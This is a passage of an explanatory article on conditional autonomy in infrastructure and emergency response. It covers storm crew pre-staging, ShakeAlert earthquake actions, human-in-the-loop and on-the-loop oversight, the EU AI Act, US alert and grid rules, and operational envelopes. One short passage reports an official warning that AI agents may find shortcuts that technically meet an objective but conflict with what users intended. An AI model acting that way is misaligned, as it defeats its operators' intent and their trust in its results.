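# Conditional autonomy in critical infrastructure: automated pre-staging and alerting within set limits

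## What conditional autonomy means in infrastructure and emergency response

Conditional autonomy is permission for an automated system to take actions from a fixed list without human approval for each one, as long as all the stated conditions hold. Operators of critical infrastructure (power grids, water works, railways and other systems that a society cannot do without) can grant it, and so can the emergency offices that respond when those systems fail. The actions may include pre-staging, which means moving people, equipment, supplies or money into place before a forecast event, and alerting, which means warning people or machines of danger.

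In an invented example, an electricity company on a stormy coast uses software that reads the national wind forecast every hour. The company's managers have given the software written permission to place up to twenty repair crews on standby if the forecast is less than six hours old and shows gusts of 90 kilometres an hour or more over the service area within the next 36 hours. The software messages the crews, books them rooms near the depots and logs the cost, all without asking anyone first. A duty manager sees the call-up on a screen and can cancel it. Engineers sometimes cut power to a district in high wind to keep a fallen line from starting a fire, but the software may only recommend this, not do it.

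The gust forecast of 90 kilometres an hour is the trigger, the measured or forecast value at which a pre-agreed action starts. The operational envelope is the set of written limits on where and when a system may act alone, on what evidence, and how far. It includes the age of the forecast, the service area, the 36 hours and the cap of twenty crews. If the weather feed stops, the software is outside its envelope and switches to its fallback state, a safe condition that the managers chose beforehand. In this example, it calls up no more crews, leaves those already on standby where they are, and telephones the duty manager.

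Permission to act autonomously applies to a particular action rather than to a whole program. The same program is allowed to put crews on standby but not to cut power, because a needless standby costs some wages and a few hotel rooms, while a needless power cut can stop a lift between floors or a breathing machine in someone's home. Whether the company's storm system is autonomous therefore depends on which action, and which part of the work behind it, is meant.

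### Four stages of the work

The usual way of dividing that work comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which separates four functions that designers can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. In a single system, each function can have a different level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The two actions in the storm example divide as follows.

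| Stage | Placing crews on standby | Cutting power to a district |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software reads the forecast and the line sensors | Software reads the forecast and the line sensors |
| Analysing it | Software estimates how many lines will fail, and where | Software estimates how many lines will fail, and where |
| Choosing an action | Software picks the crews and depots, up to twenty crews | Software recommends, an engineer decides |
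| Carrying it out | Software sends the call-up | An engineer opens the switches |

The columns match for the first two stages and differ at the third, so when an organisation announces that it uses AI for storms, it may mean only the first two. Much of the current interest is in those stages. Greenberg and Anderson (2026), in *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management*, drew on workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 American organisations. Participants most often named predictive analysis and the synthesis of information as valuable uses. Fewer named automating parts of the alert process.

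Parasuraman and his co-authors proposed judging any such design first by its effects on the people who work with it, and second by its reliability and how serious the consequences of its decisions are. They reasoned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can add new demands for coordination. The duty manager in the example used to decide whether to call crews. Now the manager watches a screen and decides whether to undo a call-up, which is a different and perhaps duller job. An infrastructure operator might still want to give the severity of errors equal rank, because it separates the two columns of the table.

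The stages also affect one another. Suppose the software shows the engineer a single recommendation, to cut power to the harbour district, with ten minutes left to decide. The engineer formally makes the choice, but the software's analysis has already removed most of the alternatives. An assessor who looked only at who presses the button would overstate how much a person is deciding.

### In the loop, on the loop, and the circuit breaker

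At the third stage, a human is "in the loop", meaning a person must approve each action before it happens. At the fourth, a human is "on the loop", meaning the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) say the crucial distinction in overseeing AI in infrastructure is whether a person's approval is part of the decision or the person can only override it.

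The practical difference shows when nobody answers. If the duty manager is asleep, a system with a human in the loop does nothing, while a system with a human on the loop goes ahead. Choosing between them therefore means choosing whether an absent manager could leave crews at home when a storm hits or send them to hotels for a storm that never arrives.

Sharma and Pursiainen add two arrangements. The first is fully automated operation, in which no person routinely takes part. They reserve it for tasks such as balancing grid load within milliseconds, where people are physically too slow. The second is human command, in which people set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds, and the machine works within them. They propose supervision with override for predictive maintenance and steady operation, prior approval for restoring service after a failure, and human command for large crises.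 They argue for this allocation from law, technical standards and crisis research, but present no measurements of how well each pairing performs.

They also expect one installation to run several modes at once or switch between them, and conditional autonomy does combine them. The managers who wrote the permission are in command. The duty manager is on the loop for actions within its limits, and an engineer is in the loop for anything off the list, such as the power cut. People still make most of the judgements in advance, when they have time to argue about the limits but cannot see the particular storm. Sharma and Pursiainen's main worry is that AI systems cope with the kind of variation found in their training data but do badly with cascading failures and real novelty. Limits written in advance have a similar weakness, since managers can only provide for what they thought of.

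Conditional autonomy differs from ordinary fixed automation. A circuit breaker opens when the current through it exceeds a set value for a set time. Nobody approves the action, and nobody could, yet few people would say the breaker has been given discretion. It has only one response, and it measures the danger directly on the wire it protects, so it doesn't need to check whether its data are out of date. The storm software acts on a forecast of something that may not happen. It chooses among crews and depots, and its permission to act depends on conditions outside what it controls, such as the age of a weather file.

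The border between conditional autonomy and simple automation, such as a breaker, is not sharp. A rule that called the same five crews at every forecast of 90 kilometres an hour would be nearly as rigid as a breaker, but it would still need an envelope because forecasts go wrong in ways that a current reading seldom does. Conditional autonomy also doesn't require AI, since a few lines of ordinary code could run the whole standby scheme. Machine learning makes the second and third stages more capable, but usually harder to check.

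### How the driving standards use the word

Readers probably know the term "conditional automation" from cars, where it means something else. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines the scale from Level 0 to Level 5, calls Level 3 "conditional driving automation." A Level 3 system does all of the driving within a defined set of road, weather and speed conditions. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, the driver need not watch the road during this time but must remain available. When the system fails or is about to leave its conditions, it issues a request to intervene, and the person must either drive on or bring the car to a safe state. A Level 4 system brings the car to a safe state by itself, even if the passenger doesn't respond to the alert.

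On this point, conditional autonomy in infrastructure is closer to Level 4. When the envelope fails, the storm software enters its fallback state without human help. It also telephones the duty manager, but its safety must not depend on a quick answer, partly because many agencies have few staff. More than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have one full-time employee or none, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff, according to figures cited by Greenberg and Anderson. If a design needs an alert person to take over at three in the morning, there will often be nobody available. Under the driving standard, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still counts as the person responsible for taking over, because the levels are defined by what the designer intended, not by how users behave.

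Utilities differ from cars in what counts as a safe fallback. Stopping at the roadside usually reduces the danger for a car, but a utility that stops acting as a storm approaches may increase it, because its crews will still be at home when the storm arrives. A utility's fallback state therefore has to account for the risk of doing nothing.

SAE International also excludes warnings and momentary interventions, such as emergency braking, from its scale because they do not take over driving for a sustained period. Alerting would be excluded for the same reason. The standard avoids the word "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and commands rather than govern themselves. That objection is fair, but "autonomy" in "conditional autonomy" has the narrower sense of delegated permission and does not imply that the machine has a will or independence.

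### Counting right and wrong actions

When a system relies on forecasts to decide whether to act, there are four possible outcomes. In a hit, the system acts before an event. In a miss, it fails to act before one. In a false alarm, it acts but no event follows. In a correct inaction, it doesn't act and no event follows. Correct inaction is the easiest to forget because nobody records it.

Suppose the storm software has handled ten forecasts, with highest gusts of 55, 60, 70, 82, 85, 92, 95, 98, 105 and 110 kilometres an hour. Damaging wind followed four of them, the forecasts of 85, 95, 105 and 110. With the trigger at 90, the counts are as follows.

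| | Damaging wind came | No damaging wind came |
|---|---|---|
| Software called up crews | 3 hits | 2 false alarms |
| Software did not call up crews | 1 miss | 4 correct inactions |

The software acted before three of the four damaging winds, but two of its five call-ups were false alarms. A vendor could cite the first figure and a critic the second, though both come from the same ten forecasts. The share of correct calls, seven in ten, is less informative than either. If the managers raise the trigger to 100, that share rises to eight in ten because the software correctly stays inactive in all six quiet spells, but it misses two of the four storms. If they lower the trigger to 80, it catches all four storms but raises three false alarms, and the share is again seven in ten. Events worth preparing for are usually rare, so a system that almost never acts can look very accurate.

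Sharma and Pursiainen similarly distinguish errors of omission, where a system fails to act when it should, from errors of commission, where it acts inappropriately. Errors of commission include more than false alarms. If the software calls up crews before a real storm but sends them to the wrong end of the coast, that is an error of commission, yet it counts as a hit in the table. The four counts measure only whether the system acted at the right times, so somebody has to check separately that it did the right thing.

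Lead time is the time between a trigger and the arrival of the hazard. If the forecast crosses 90 at six in the evening and the wind arrives at six the next morning, the lead time is twelve hours. If crews need five hours to load their trucks and reach the depots, the call-up has to go out by one in the morning. A later call-up should count as a miss, however good the forecast was.

Waiting for approval uses up part of the same twelve hours. The request may sit unread until two, and the company then loses the chance to prepare for a storm it had correctly forecast. If the manager reliably answers within half an hour, approval uses little of that time and may stop a false alarm, so the case for letting the software act alone is weak. The case grows stronger as the lead time shrinks towards the time the action itself needs. An earthquake warning may leave only seconds, which is too little time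 for any approval step.

### Adoption in 2026

On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations. Some of them already use it to predict outages, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Greenberg and Anderson found in August 2026 that sophisticated AI was not yet widespread among emergency managers, though vendors were already offering more than 1,100 products, according to a count StateScoop reported. One city in their workshops is building dispatch software that will send notifications automatically when an emergency occurs, once a person has approved them.

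## Choosing the actions a system may take alone

The managers in the storm example let their software put crews on standby but left the decision to cut power to an engineer. Those two actions were easy to compare, but an organisation with thirty or forty candidate actions needs a way to sort them. It should sort them before it writes limits or picks a trigger, because a good trigger can't make a dangerous action safe to delegate.

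### Six tests for an action

Six questions settle most cases.

1. Can someone undo the action, and what would that cost in time and money?
2. How much harm does it do if no hazard arrives, or if it happens in the wrong place?
3. How much harm follows if it comes late or not at all?
4. How long is there to decide, compared with the time a competent person needs to review the case?
5. How many people does it reach?
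6. Does it use up something that others may need, such as contractors, ambulances or road space?

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes a similar list for AI systems that write, defend and attack software. It covers consequence, reversibility and time, and adds whether an independent check on the result exists and whether an adversary can tamper with the inputs. The two added criteria depend largely on the data that feeds the system, so the same action may pass with one data feed and fail with another. Reach and shared resources matter less in software security because, for example, a company that blocks a suspicious internet address takes nothing from other companies.

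Ghanem ranks reversibility first because a mistake that can be undone wastes resources instead of doing lasting harm. That reasoning works for putting crews on standby, but it is harder to apply to public earthquake alerts. An alert can't be taken back, yet it is worth automating because a needless alert does little harm to nearly everyone and a late one is useless.

Ranking the questions is better than scoring them with points, because a points score could let a large benefit on one question offset a possible death on another. It is safer to start with the harm a wrong action would cause. If that harm is serious and permanent, a person should approve the action whenever time allows. If there is no time, the organisation should delegate the action only if acting late is clearly worse than acting wrongly. Otherwise, the system should not be able to take the action at all.

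### Conditions for acting on earthquake warnings

ShakeAlert, the earthquake early warning system for California, Oregon and Washington, shows how an agency can apply such tests. The United States Geological Survey (USGS) runs it and publishes estimates of an earthquake's size and shaking within seconds. Licensed partners turn those estimates into warnings for people or commands to machines. The machine actions in USGS's June 2021 *FAQ* for prospective partners include slowing trains, recalling lifts, opening fire station doors, closing water and gas valves, and starting generators.

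A partner normally begins with a pilot project. According to SDAO's *Access ShakeAlert® Earthquake Early Warning Messages for Automated Action*, a guide from the Special Districts Association of Oregon, a pilot must meet six conditions:

- The partner can test it with ShakeAlert's test notifications and data streams.
- It tolerates false, missed and late alerts, and wrong estimates of shaking.
- Its actions have no potential to cause injury, damage or loss.
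- Its triggers and actions are fast enough to be effective.
- The partner trains the people who receive alerts in how to respond.
- The partner accepts the terms of the USGS pilot licence.

The guide is undated, but the conditions are probably more than four years old. Its author was Oregon's ShakeAlert coordinator at the time, and USGS's *ShakeAlert® Licensing Pathway* (2022) lists someone else in that post.

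The designer first assumes that the signal will sometimes be wrong, works out what each action would do then, and keeps the actions that still meet the conditions on tolerance and harm. Designers usually start instead by picking the most valuable response, and then improve the detector until its errors become bearable.

An earthquake alert system may open a fire station door on its own because the consequences of an error are tolerable. If the alert is false, the door stands open until a firefighter closes it. If the system misses the earthquake or reacts too late, the door may jam shut, as it might have done without any automation. The system should not shut off the gas to a whole town on its own, even though this could prevent fires in a real earthquake and may well offer the larger benefit. After a false alert, technicians would have to visit every building and relight its appliances,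 and some homes could go unheated for days.

Missed alerts are tolerable only while the older protection stays in place. If a railway removed its trackside shaking sensors because ShakeAlert seemed to make them redundant, a missed alert would leave its trains less safe than before.

Read literally, the ban on any potential for loss would exclude almost every action, since even slowing a train delays its passengers. In its 2018 plan for ShakeAlert, USGS listed an Oregon utility among the early pilots. The utility would close valves and gates and trip hydroelectric generators, losing some output if the alert was false. A sensible reading of the ban permits small, recoverable losses and excludes anything that could hurt someone or break equipment. The partner and USGS then have to agree on which actions qualify.

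Actions a system takes alone must cause little disruption, because most of them will turn out to be needless. As USGS explained in the plan, automated systems that need the longest warning have to act on a low estimate, even though most such earthquakes won't grow enough to damage their site. Waiting to find out would use up most of the warning. Earthquakes also become about ten times as common with each step down the magnitude scale, so a railway that lowers its trigger from magnitude 5 to magnitude 4 should expect roughly ten times as many slowdowns. USGS doesn't count the alerts behind needless slowdowns as false, because a real earthquake occurred. The railway does experience them as false alarms, so its false-alarm rate will be higher than the official one, which the plan limited to one alert in ten.

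Newer rules also test the software. USGS's *Technical Performance Report Guidelines for License to Operate Conversion* (2025) requires a partner to show that its product can cope with lost connections, overlapping earthquakes, abrupt changes in the estimates, and notices that an earlier alert was false. The judgement about harm still has to come first, because these tests cover how a product handles messages, and a product could pass them all while operating a machine that should never have been on the list.

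USGS also grants permission in steps. Under the evaluation licence in its *Licensing Pathway* (2020), an organisation may monitor the data but may not take any action based on it, even closing a door. The full licence that follows a successful pilot covers only the functions it specifically describes.

### What a cancellation can undo

Being able to cancel an alert does not by itself make it safe to automate, because a cancellation only prevents further reactions, and the warning before an earthquake lasts seconds. USGS's *Technical Engagement Start-Up Guide* (2025) says that when ShakeAlert reports an earthquake that never happened, a cancellation should follow within minutes. By then drivers have braked and people have taken cover under tables. USGS had already concluded in 2018 that alerts are active too briefly for a human reviewer to cancel them, so they can only be retracted afterwards.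 USGS's *Pilot License Agreement* (2025) obliges partners to pass on every follow-up message, which corrects what people believe but cannot undo injuries, such as a wrist broken on the stairs.

A tiny risk per person can become a likely injury when an alert reaches enough people. If one person in a million breaks a bone while reacting to a needless alert, an alert to five million phones would injure five people on average. Repeated false alarms may also change how people respond to the next warning. The USGS thresholds of June 2021 fit this reasoning. Partners could trigger machines from an estimated magnitude of 4.0, but USGS reserved wireless alerts to the general public for 5.0 and above.

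An estimate may change after a machine has begun acting on it. USGS warns partners that an earthquake's estimated magnitude can start above the trigger and then drop below it, and that a large earthquake can bring twenty or more updates in under a minute. A train that slows at the first estimate shouldn't speed up at the second and brake again at the third. Holding it at low speed until a controller releases it avoids this, though it delays the train by a few minutes.

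Pre-staging can be only partly reversed. Crews can go home and trucks can turn round, but the company can't recover the money and time already spent. Suppose the storm company calls up twenty crews of three people, pays each person 600 dollars for the day and 150 for a room, and the storm turns out to sea. The company has spent 45,000 dollars, and it may have sixty tired people who need rest before they can work again. A generator takes longer to recover. If it is five hours from its depot when the forecast shifts, it can't protect any site during the five-hour drive back.

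Ghanem would give advance permission only to actions that the organisation can reverse within a time it can tolerate. For pre-staging, that means writing down how many hours a reversal would take and what it would cost, because calling an action "reversible" leaves out both.

An automated action may also harm other organisations. For example, suppose three utilities share a pool of fifty contract crews, and each utility's software may call up twenty. That limit looks modest for any one utility, but if the same forecast triggers all three programs, they will request sixty crews. The first two utilities to ask will get twenty each, leaving only ten for the third, which may have the worst damage. A lower cap for each utility would prevent this, but the utilities would have to agree on it.

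### Eight actions compared

The table below applies the six tests to eight actions. The ratings are judgements about a typical case, and local facts can change them.

The last column uses three of Sharma and Pursiainen's four oversight modes: full automation, a human on the loop and a human in the loop. The fourth, human command, applies to every row because people write all the permissions.

| Action | Can it be undone? | Harm if wrong | Harm if late | Time to decide | People reached | Takes from others? | Oversight |
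|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew standby | Yes, for wages and rooms | Low | Slower repairs | Hours to days | Tens | Yes, if companies share crews | On the loop, with a cap |
| Moving a generator | Yes, after hours on the road | Low for a spare, high if another site needs it | High for a hospital or water pump | Hours to days | All who rely on either site | Yes | On the loop for spares, otherwise in the loop |
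| Opening a shelter | Partly, once people have arrived | Low to moderate | High in floods or severe cold | Hours | Hundreds | Yes, staff and beds | In the loop |
| Releasing relief money | Rarely, once paid | Less money for the next disaster | Families meet the hazard unprepared | Days | Thousands | Yes, a fixed fund | In the loop, or on the loop up to an agreed sum |
| Slowing a train | Yes, within minutes | Low, mainly delay | Very high | Seconds | Hundreds | Little | Fully automated |
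| Public earthquake alert | No, only corrected | Small for each person, larger in total | Very high | Seconds | Up to millions | Little | Fully automated |
| Evacuation order | No, once people are on the road | High | Very high | Minutes to days | Thousands or more | Yes, roads, ambulances and shelters | In the loop |
| Cutting power to a district | Supply returns, but some harm is permanent | High | High, if lines start fires | Usually hours | Thousands | Yes, power for water pumps and phone masts | In the loop |

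A controller may well be watching when the train slows or the earthquake alert goes out, but can't intervene in the few seconds available. An operator who calls this human supervision is overstating the controller's role.

The hardest case to decide is whether a system may release relief money alone. The money is hard to recover once sent, which is a reason to require approval, and there are usually days in which to get it. But a fund's managers can settle the sum, the recipients and the trigger before the flood season starts, and the money may still do some good if the flood never comes. After that, another committee meeting would probably delay the payment more than it would improve the decision.

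Whether a system may take an action alone can depend on how much time is available. The power cut in the table is a precaution against fire, and the forecast gives hours of warning. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation for preventing cascading electrical failures, which can mean disconnecting a district within seconds.

Evacuation raises the same difficulty when a dam starts to fail and leaves only minutes to act. It may then be better to automate a smaller action, such as sounding a siren and sending a message that the dam is in danger, while an official decides whether to order an evacuation. Other actions also have smaller first steps that software can take. It can call shelter staff and reserve the building without opening it, and it can send engineers to the switches before anyone decides to cut the power.

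### The argument from surprise

Sharma and Pursiainen argue that people should stay involved because AI copes badly with events unlike its training data. They say a crisis may come from a risk that nobody properly understood, from something people knew about but didn't recognise as a risk, or from something nobody had imagined. A small fault can also spread between networks, often through electricity or communications. In conditions that no rule covers, an automated system may do nothing, fall back on a brittle routine, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They think more advanced AI won't remove the problem because such crises will always involve surprises, so people will still have to interpret events and improvise.

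Their account of how systems fail is plausible, but their claim about more advanced AI goes further than their evidence, which comes from the crisis literature rather than from trials. Ghanem describes a result that suggests otherwise. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems operating under a rule that barred human involvement found 54 of 63 planted software flaws, along with 18 real ones that were previously unknown. However, unfamiliar problems are easier to handle in software because a system can test a suspected flaw repeatedly in isolation, which a utility can't do with a flood.

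One reply to the argument is that people also do badly in a crisis, as Sharma and Pursiainen concede. Under stress, people misjudge more often, notice less and tolerate less complexity, and a stream of AI alerts can add to the load. Ghanem warns that people who must approve many actions become complacent, so requiring approval doesn't guarantee that they check each action properly. Another reply is that some hazards, such as earthquakes, leave no time for approval, so if the system doesn't act automatically, often no action is taken.

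Both replies weaken the case for an approver, but the software is still no better at handling a surprise. In a bad enough crisis, the software and the exhausted manager may both be wrong. Choosing the actions carefully beforehand is a more dependable protection. An action that does little harm after a false signal will usually do little harm in an unfamiliar situation, so the earthquake pilot conditions are useful well beyond earthquakes.

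An action that people rated as harmless with certain conditions in mind may be dangerous in others. Twenty crews waiting in a seafront hotel are safe enough in a windstorm, but not if the sea comes over the wall. Someone must therefore have the authority to withdraw the system's permission to act alone when conditions change, even if the software is working as designed.

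## Establishing who may authorise the automation and who answers for it

The storm company's managers could let software call up their own crews because that decision was already theirs. Many other actions need someone else's authority. In the United States, for example, governors, mayors or county officials usually order evacuations, and only approved public bodies can send a warning to every phone in an area. An organisation can't give software a power it doesn't hold, so it first has to find out who can authorise each action.

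It also has to name who is responsible for what. At the storm company, the head of operations might be responsible for the limits, sign every change to the trigger or the cap, and renew the permission before each storm season. The duty manager should be able to suspend the system at any hour without asking anyone. If the software sends crews to the wrong end of the coast, the company answers to its customers and its regulator, and it shouldn't blame a duty manager who had two minutes to notice the mistake on a screen.

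### Whether a machine can use an official's power

When a statute gives a power to a public official, it may be unlawful for a machine to exercise that power. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated official decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian appeal court considered a computer-generated letter that appeared to excuse a taxpayer from paying interest. The majority held that the tax office had made no decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. Some Australian statutes avoid this problem by treating a computer's output as the minister's decision.

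An official can reduce the legal risk by deciding in advance. For example, the director of a relief fund can sign an order to pay each registered household a fixed sum if the river forecast passes a stated level, so that the software only checks the forecast. Having the software assess whether a payment is justified would delegate the director's judgement. Even a signed order may fail if the statute requires the director to consider the circumstances when each payment is made, so a lawyer should check the statute before anyone writes code.

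### High-risk systems in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main duties for infrastructure to uses it classes as high-risk. The high-risk uses in Annex III include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The Act's preamble gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. Annex III also includes AI that evaluates emergency calls, dispatches police, fire or ambulance crews, sets their priorities, or triages emergency patients.

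The table applies that list to six uses. The classifications are interpretations, because the high-risk rules have yet to take effect.

| Use of AI | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Calling up repair crews before a storm | Probably not high-risk, since an error mainly delays repairs |
| Cutting power to prevent fires | Probably high-risk, as a safety component in electricity supply |
| Choosing which ambulance answers a call | High-risk |
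| Moving ambulances towards a forecast flood | Unclear, because nobody has called yet |
| Sending a public earthquake alert | Not on the list |
| Slowing a train | Mainly a matter for EU railway law |

Software that only applies rules written by people, such as the storm company's trigger of 90 kilometres an hour, may not count as AI under the Act. The law could therefore treat two systems differently even though they take the same action and do the same harm when they are wrong.

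Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The oversight must suit the risk, the context and the degree of autonomy. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action in infrastructure or dispatch, so a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, can be enough. The organisation using the system (the "deployer") must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

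A utility that builds its own AI system and puts it into service is both provider and deployer, so it can't shift responsibility to a vendor. Providers must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it. Public bodies that use AI for dispatch must first assess its effect on fundamental rights, but the Act exempts the infrastructure category from that assessment.

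None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The AI Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Act exempts systems already in use when the rules start until someone significantly changes their design, so a private utility that installs a system in November 2027 could run it outside the rules for years. For systems meant for public authorities, the 2024 text set a final deadline of August 2030.

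Separate laws govern compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim from the maker of defective software without proving negligence. A claim against a utility that used sound software badly would fall under national law.

### Public alerts and grid rules in the United States

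The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System, which carries official warnings to phones, radio and television. Federal, state, local, tribal and territorial authorities can apply to use it. An applicant needs compatible software, a signed agreement with FEMA and trained staff. State and local applicants also need a state reviewer to approve the kinds of alert they may send and the area they may cover. A privately owned electricity company would normally have to ask one of these authorities to send an alert, though it can text its own customers.

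Federal rules also limit when an authority may send phones an imminent-threat alert. The threat must be severe or extreme, require people to act at once or within the next hour, and either be under way already or have a probability above 50 per cent. An authority that automates these alerts must set its trigger within those limits, so it would need another channel to warn people of a flood with a 30 per cent chance of happening.

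The authority to alert belongs to the agency, which can use it without a person approving each alert. The USGS, for example, sends earthquake alerts to phones through FEMA's system this way.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid, which become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. They cover the high-voltage network but not local distribution, which the states regulate, so the storm company's call-ups would probably fall outside them. Under the personnel standard PER-003, operators of the high-voltage grid must staff their real-time control desks with people who hold a NERC certificate, so software can't simply replace them.

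NERC's rules for "remedial action schemes", which are very close to conditional autonomy, establish who reviews the limits and who must explain a failure. These schemes detect conditions that engineers have defined in advance, then automatically trip generators, disconnect customers or reroute power. Under the standard PRC-012, the owner must submit the design to the regional reliability coordinator and resolve any reliability problem the coordinator finds before switching the scheme on. If the scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should, the owner has 120 days to analyse what happened. Most schemes need a functional test at least every six years. These rules apply whether or not the scheme uses AI.

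### Official guidance on AI in control systems

In December 2025, nine cybersecurity and security agencies from seven countries, including America's CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint advice on using AI in the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies hold that people remain responsible for physical safety. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, partly because trouble can escalate before anyone notices, and to set thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI systems. They also say that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

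The agencies tell operators to agree roles with vendors, software suppliers and system integrators before an incident, to avoid arguments about liability during one. They also say that the operator should control when AI features are on or off, and that vendors should disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A large utility can write such terms into a contract, but a small water company may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

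CISA and its partners also concede that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than industrial equipment, and that AI may not meet the safety certification that infrastructure requires. An operator following the advice must therefore work out much of the detail alone.

In May 2026 agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued stricter advice on AI agents. These are programs, usually built on a language model, that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It says that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, and that high-impact actions should always be approved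 beforehand. An organisation's policies should also define legal accountability and name who owns the risk.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, yet they also recommend detailed controls for approving high-stakes actions, which such agents would not take. They most likely expect the agents' tasks to grow. One of their scenarios describes a purchasing agent whose permissions the organisation checked only at the start. Other agents came to rely on it, and an attacker who broke into a minor connected tool could alter contracts and approve payments. Permissions that expire unless their owner renews them would reduce this risk.

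The agencies also describe several agents jointly approving payments or updating records. When the result is wrong, nobody can tell which step caused the error because the logs are scattered. The same could happen to a relief fund if one agent read the forecast, another chose the households and another sent the money. One person should answer for the whole process, because if each agent had a different owner, each owner could show that their part worked.

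After an incident in August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks under human review. It warned that agents may find shortcuts that technically meet an objective but conflict with what the user intended.

Neither joint document is binding. The December document expressly describes any action under its advice as voluntary. The May document deals mainly with language-model agents, so it isn't an argument against the much simpler software that slows a train when an earthquake estimate crosses a threshold.

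### Handing over control and adding a non-AI safeguard

Two 2024 publications from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC help with questions that the official advice leaves open. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers controllability, the ability of a person or another system to intervene in an AI system's operation. It treats a transfer of control as a process that takes time, uses resources and can go wrong. Designers should know what state the system is in, who holds control at each moment, and what happens if the transfer is uncertain or incomplete.

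When the storm software enters its fallback state and calls the duty manager, she may need ten minutes to learn which crews have already moved. If the software gives up control as soon as it calls her, nobody is in charge during that time. A better design keeps the software in its fallback state, records that the handover is pending, and calls a deputy if the manager hasn't accepted control within a set time.

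ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI and functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with equipment that must work correctly to prevent harm. One arrangement it describes adds a non-AI safety function to equipment that an AI system controls. For example, AI might run the pumps that fill a reservoir before a heatwave, while a separate float switch cuts the power if the water rises too high. Engineers can test the switch by established methods even if they can't fully explain the AI. The arrangement works best when danger has a simple physical measure, such as water level. No comparable device can detect a misleading public warning.

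As a technical report, TR 5469 provides information rather than requirements, so a vendor can't properly claim to be certified against it. An operator could still make both ideas binding on the vendor by writing them into a contract.

### Binding rules or operator discretion

In *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment, 3 December 2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue that AI is spreading through American infrastructure faster than anyone can safeguard it. They expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in or reverse course. They mainly recommend that governments and companies build in resilience measures now, using established practice for bringing new technology into critical systems, before changes become too costly. They compare AI with the utilities' move onto the internet in the 1990s, which has left the industry struggling with cyber threats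 ever since. The comparison is a good reason to act early, but it doesn't show which rules would have worked.

New York's September order, described earlier, also requires utilities to disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the state's Public Service Commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks, as Utility Dive reported. The commission wants the audit because it is worried about false outputs, configuration errors, cyberattacks and systems that break down in unfamiliar conditions. The 60-day deadline fell on 16 November, and The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) described a plan for reports twice a year. These reports should show the commission where utilities use AI, but they won't show how often it is wrong unless they include misses and false alarms.

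The best argument for operator discretion is local knowledge. A national regulator doesn't know what wind speed brings down lines on a particular coast, and a rule requiring approval for every action would make some call-ups too late. Rules can also be delayed. The EU's duties for high-risk AI will start sixteen months later than planned, and a utility that waited for them would have had no rules to follow in the meantime.

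But discretion works only if the operator suffers the consequences of its own mistakes. The storm company pays for needless hotel rooms and will learn to avoid them. Other people suffer most of the harm when a power cut stops someone's breathing machine, or when the company's software takes contract crews that a neighbouring utility needs more. Voluntary advice is weakest in these cases because the operator loses little by ignoring it.

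No study cited here compares outcomes under binding and voluntary regimes, so the choice between them rests mainly on incentives. These favour making the procedure compulsory but letting the operator set most of the numbers, much as NERC does with remedial action schemes. For actions that could seriously harm outsiders, the law could require a named owner, an outside review before launch and an analysis after every failure. The operator would still choose the gust speed and the number of crews. The main objection is the burden on agencies with few staff. A state office could do the review for them or approve standard limits that they could adopt unchanged.

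## Writing and enforcing the operational envelope

Whoever authorises an automated action has to write down exactly what the permission covers. If the head of operations approves software that "prepares for bad weather" and specifies nothing more, the programmers will decide how bad the weather must be before the software acts and how much the company may spend. A usable envelope has eight parts.

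| Part | Question it answers | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and area | Which danger, and where? | Wind software calls up crews for a snowstorm, and they arrive without winter tyres |
| Required inputs and their health | Which data does the system need, and what proves they are sound? | It acts on yesterday's forecast |
| Permitted actions | What may it do alone, only propose, or never do? | It can do anything its passwords allow |
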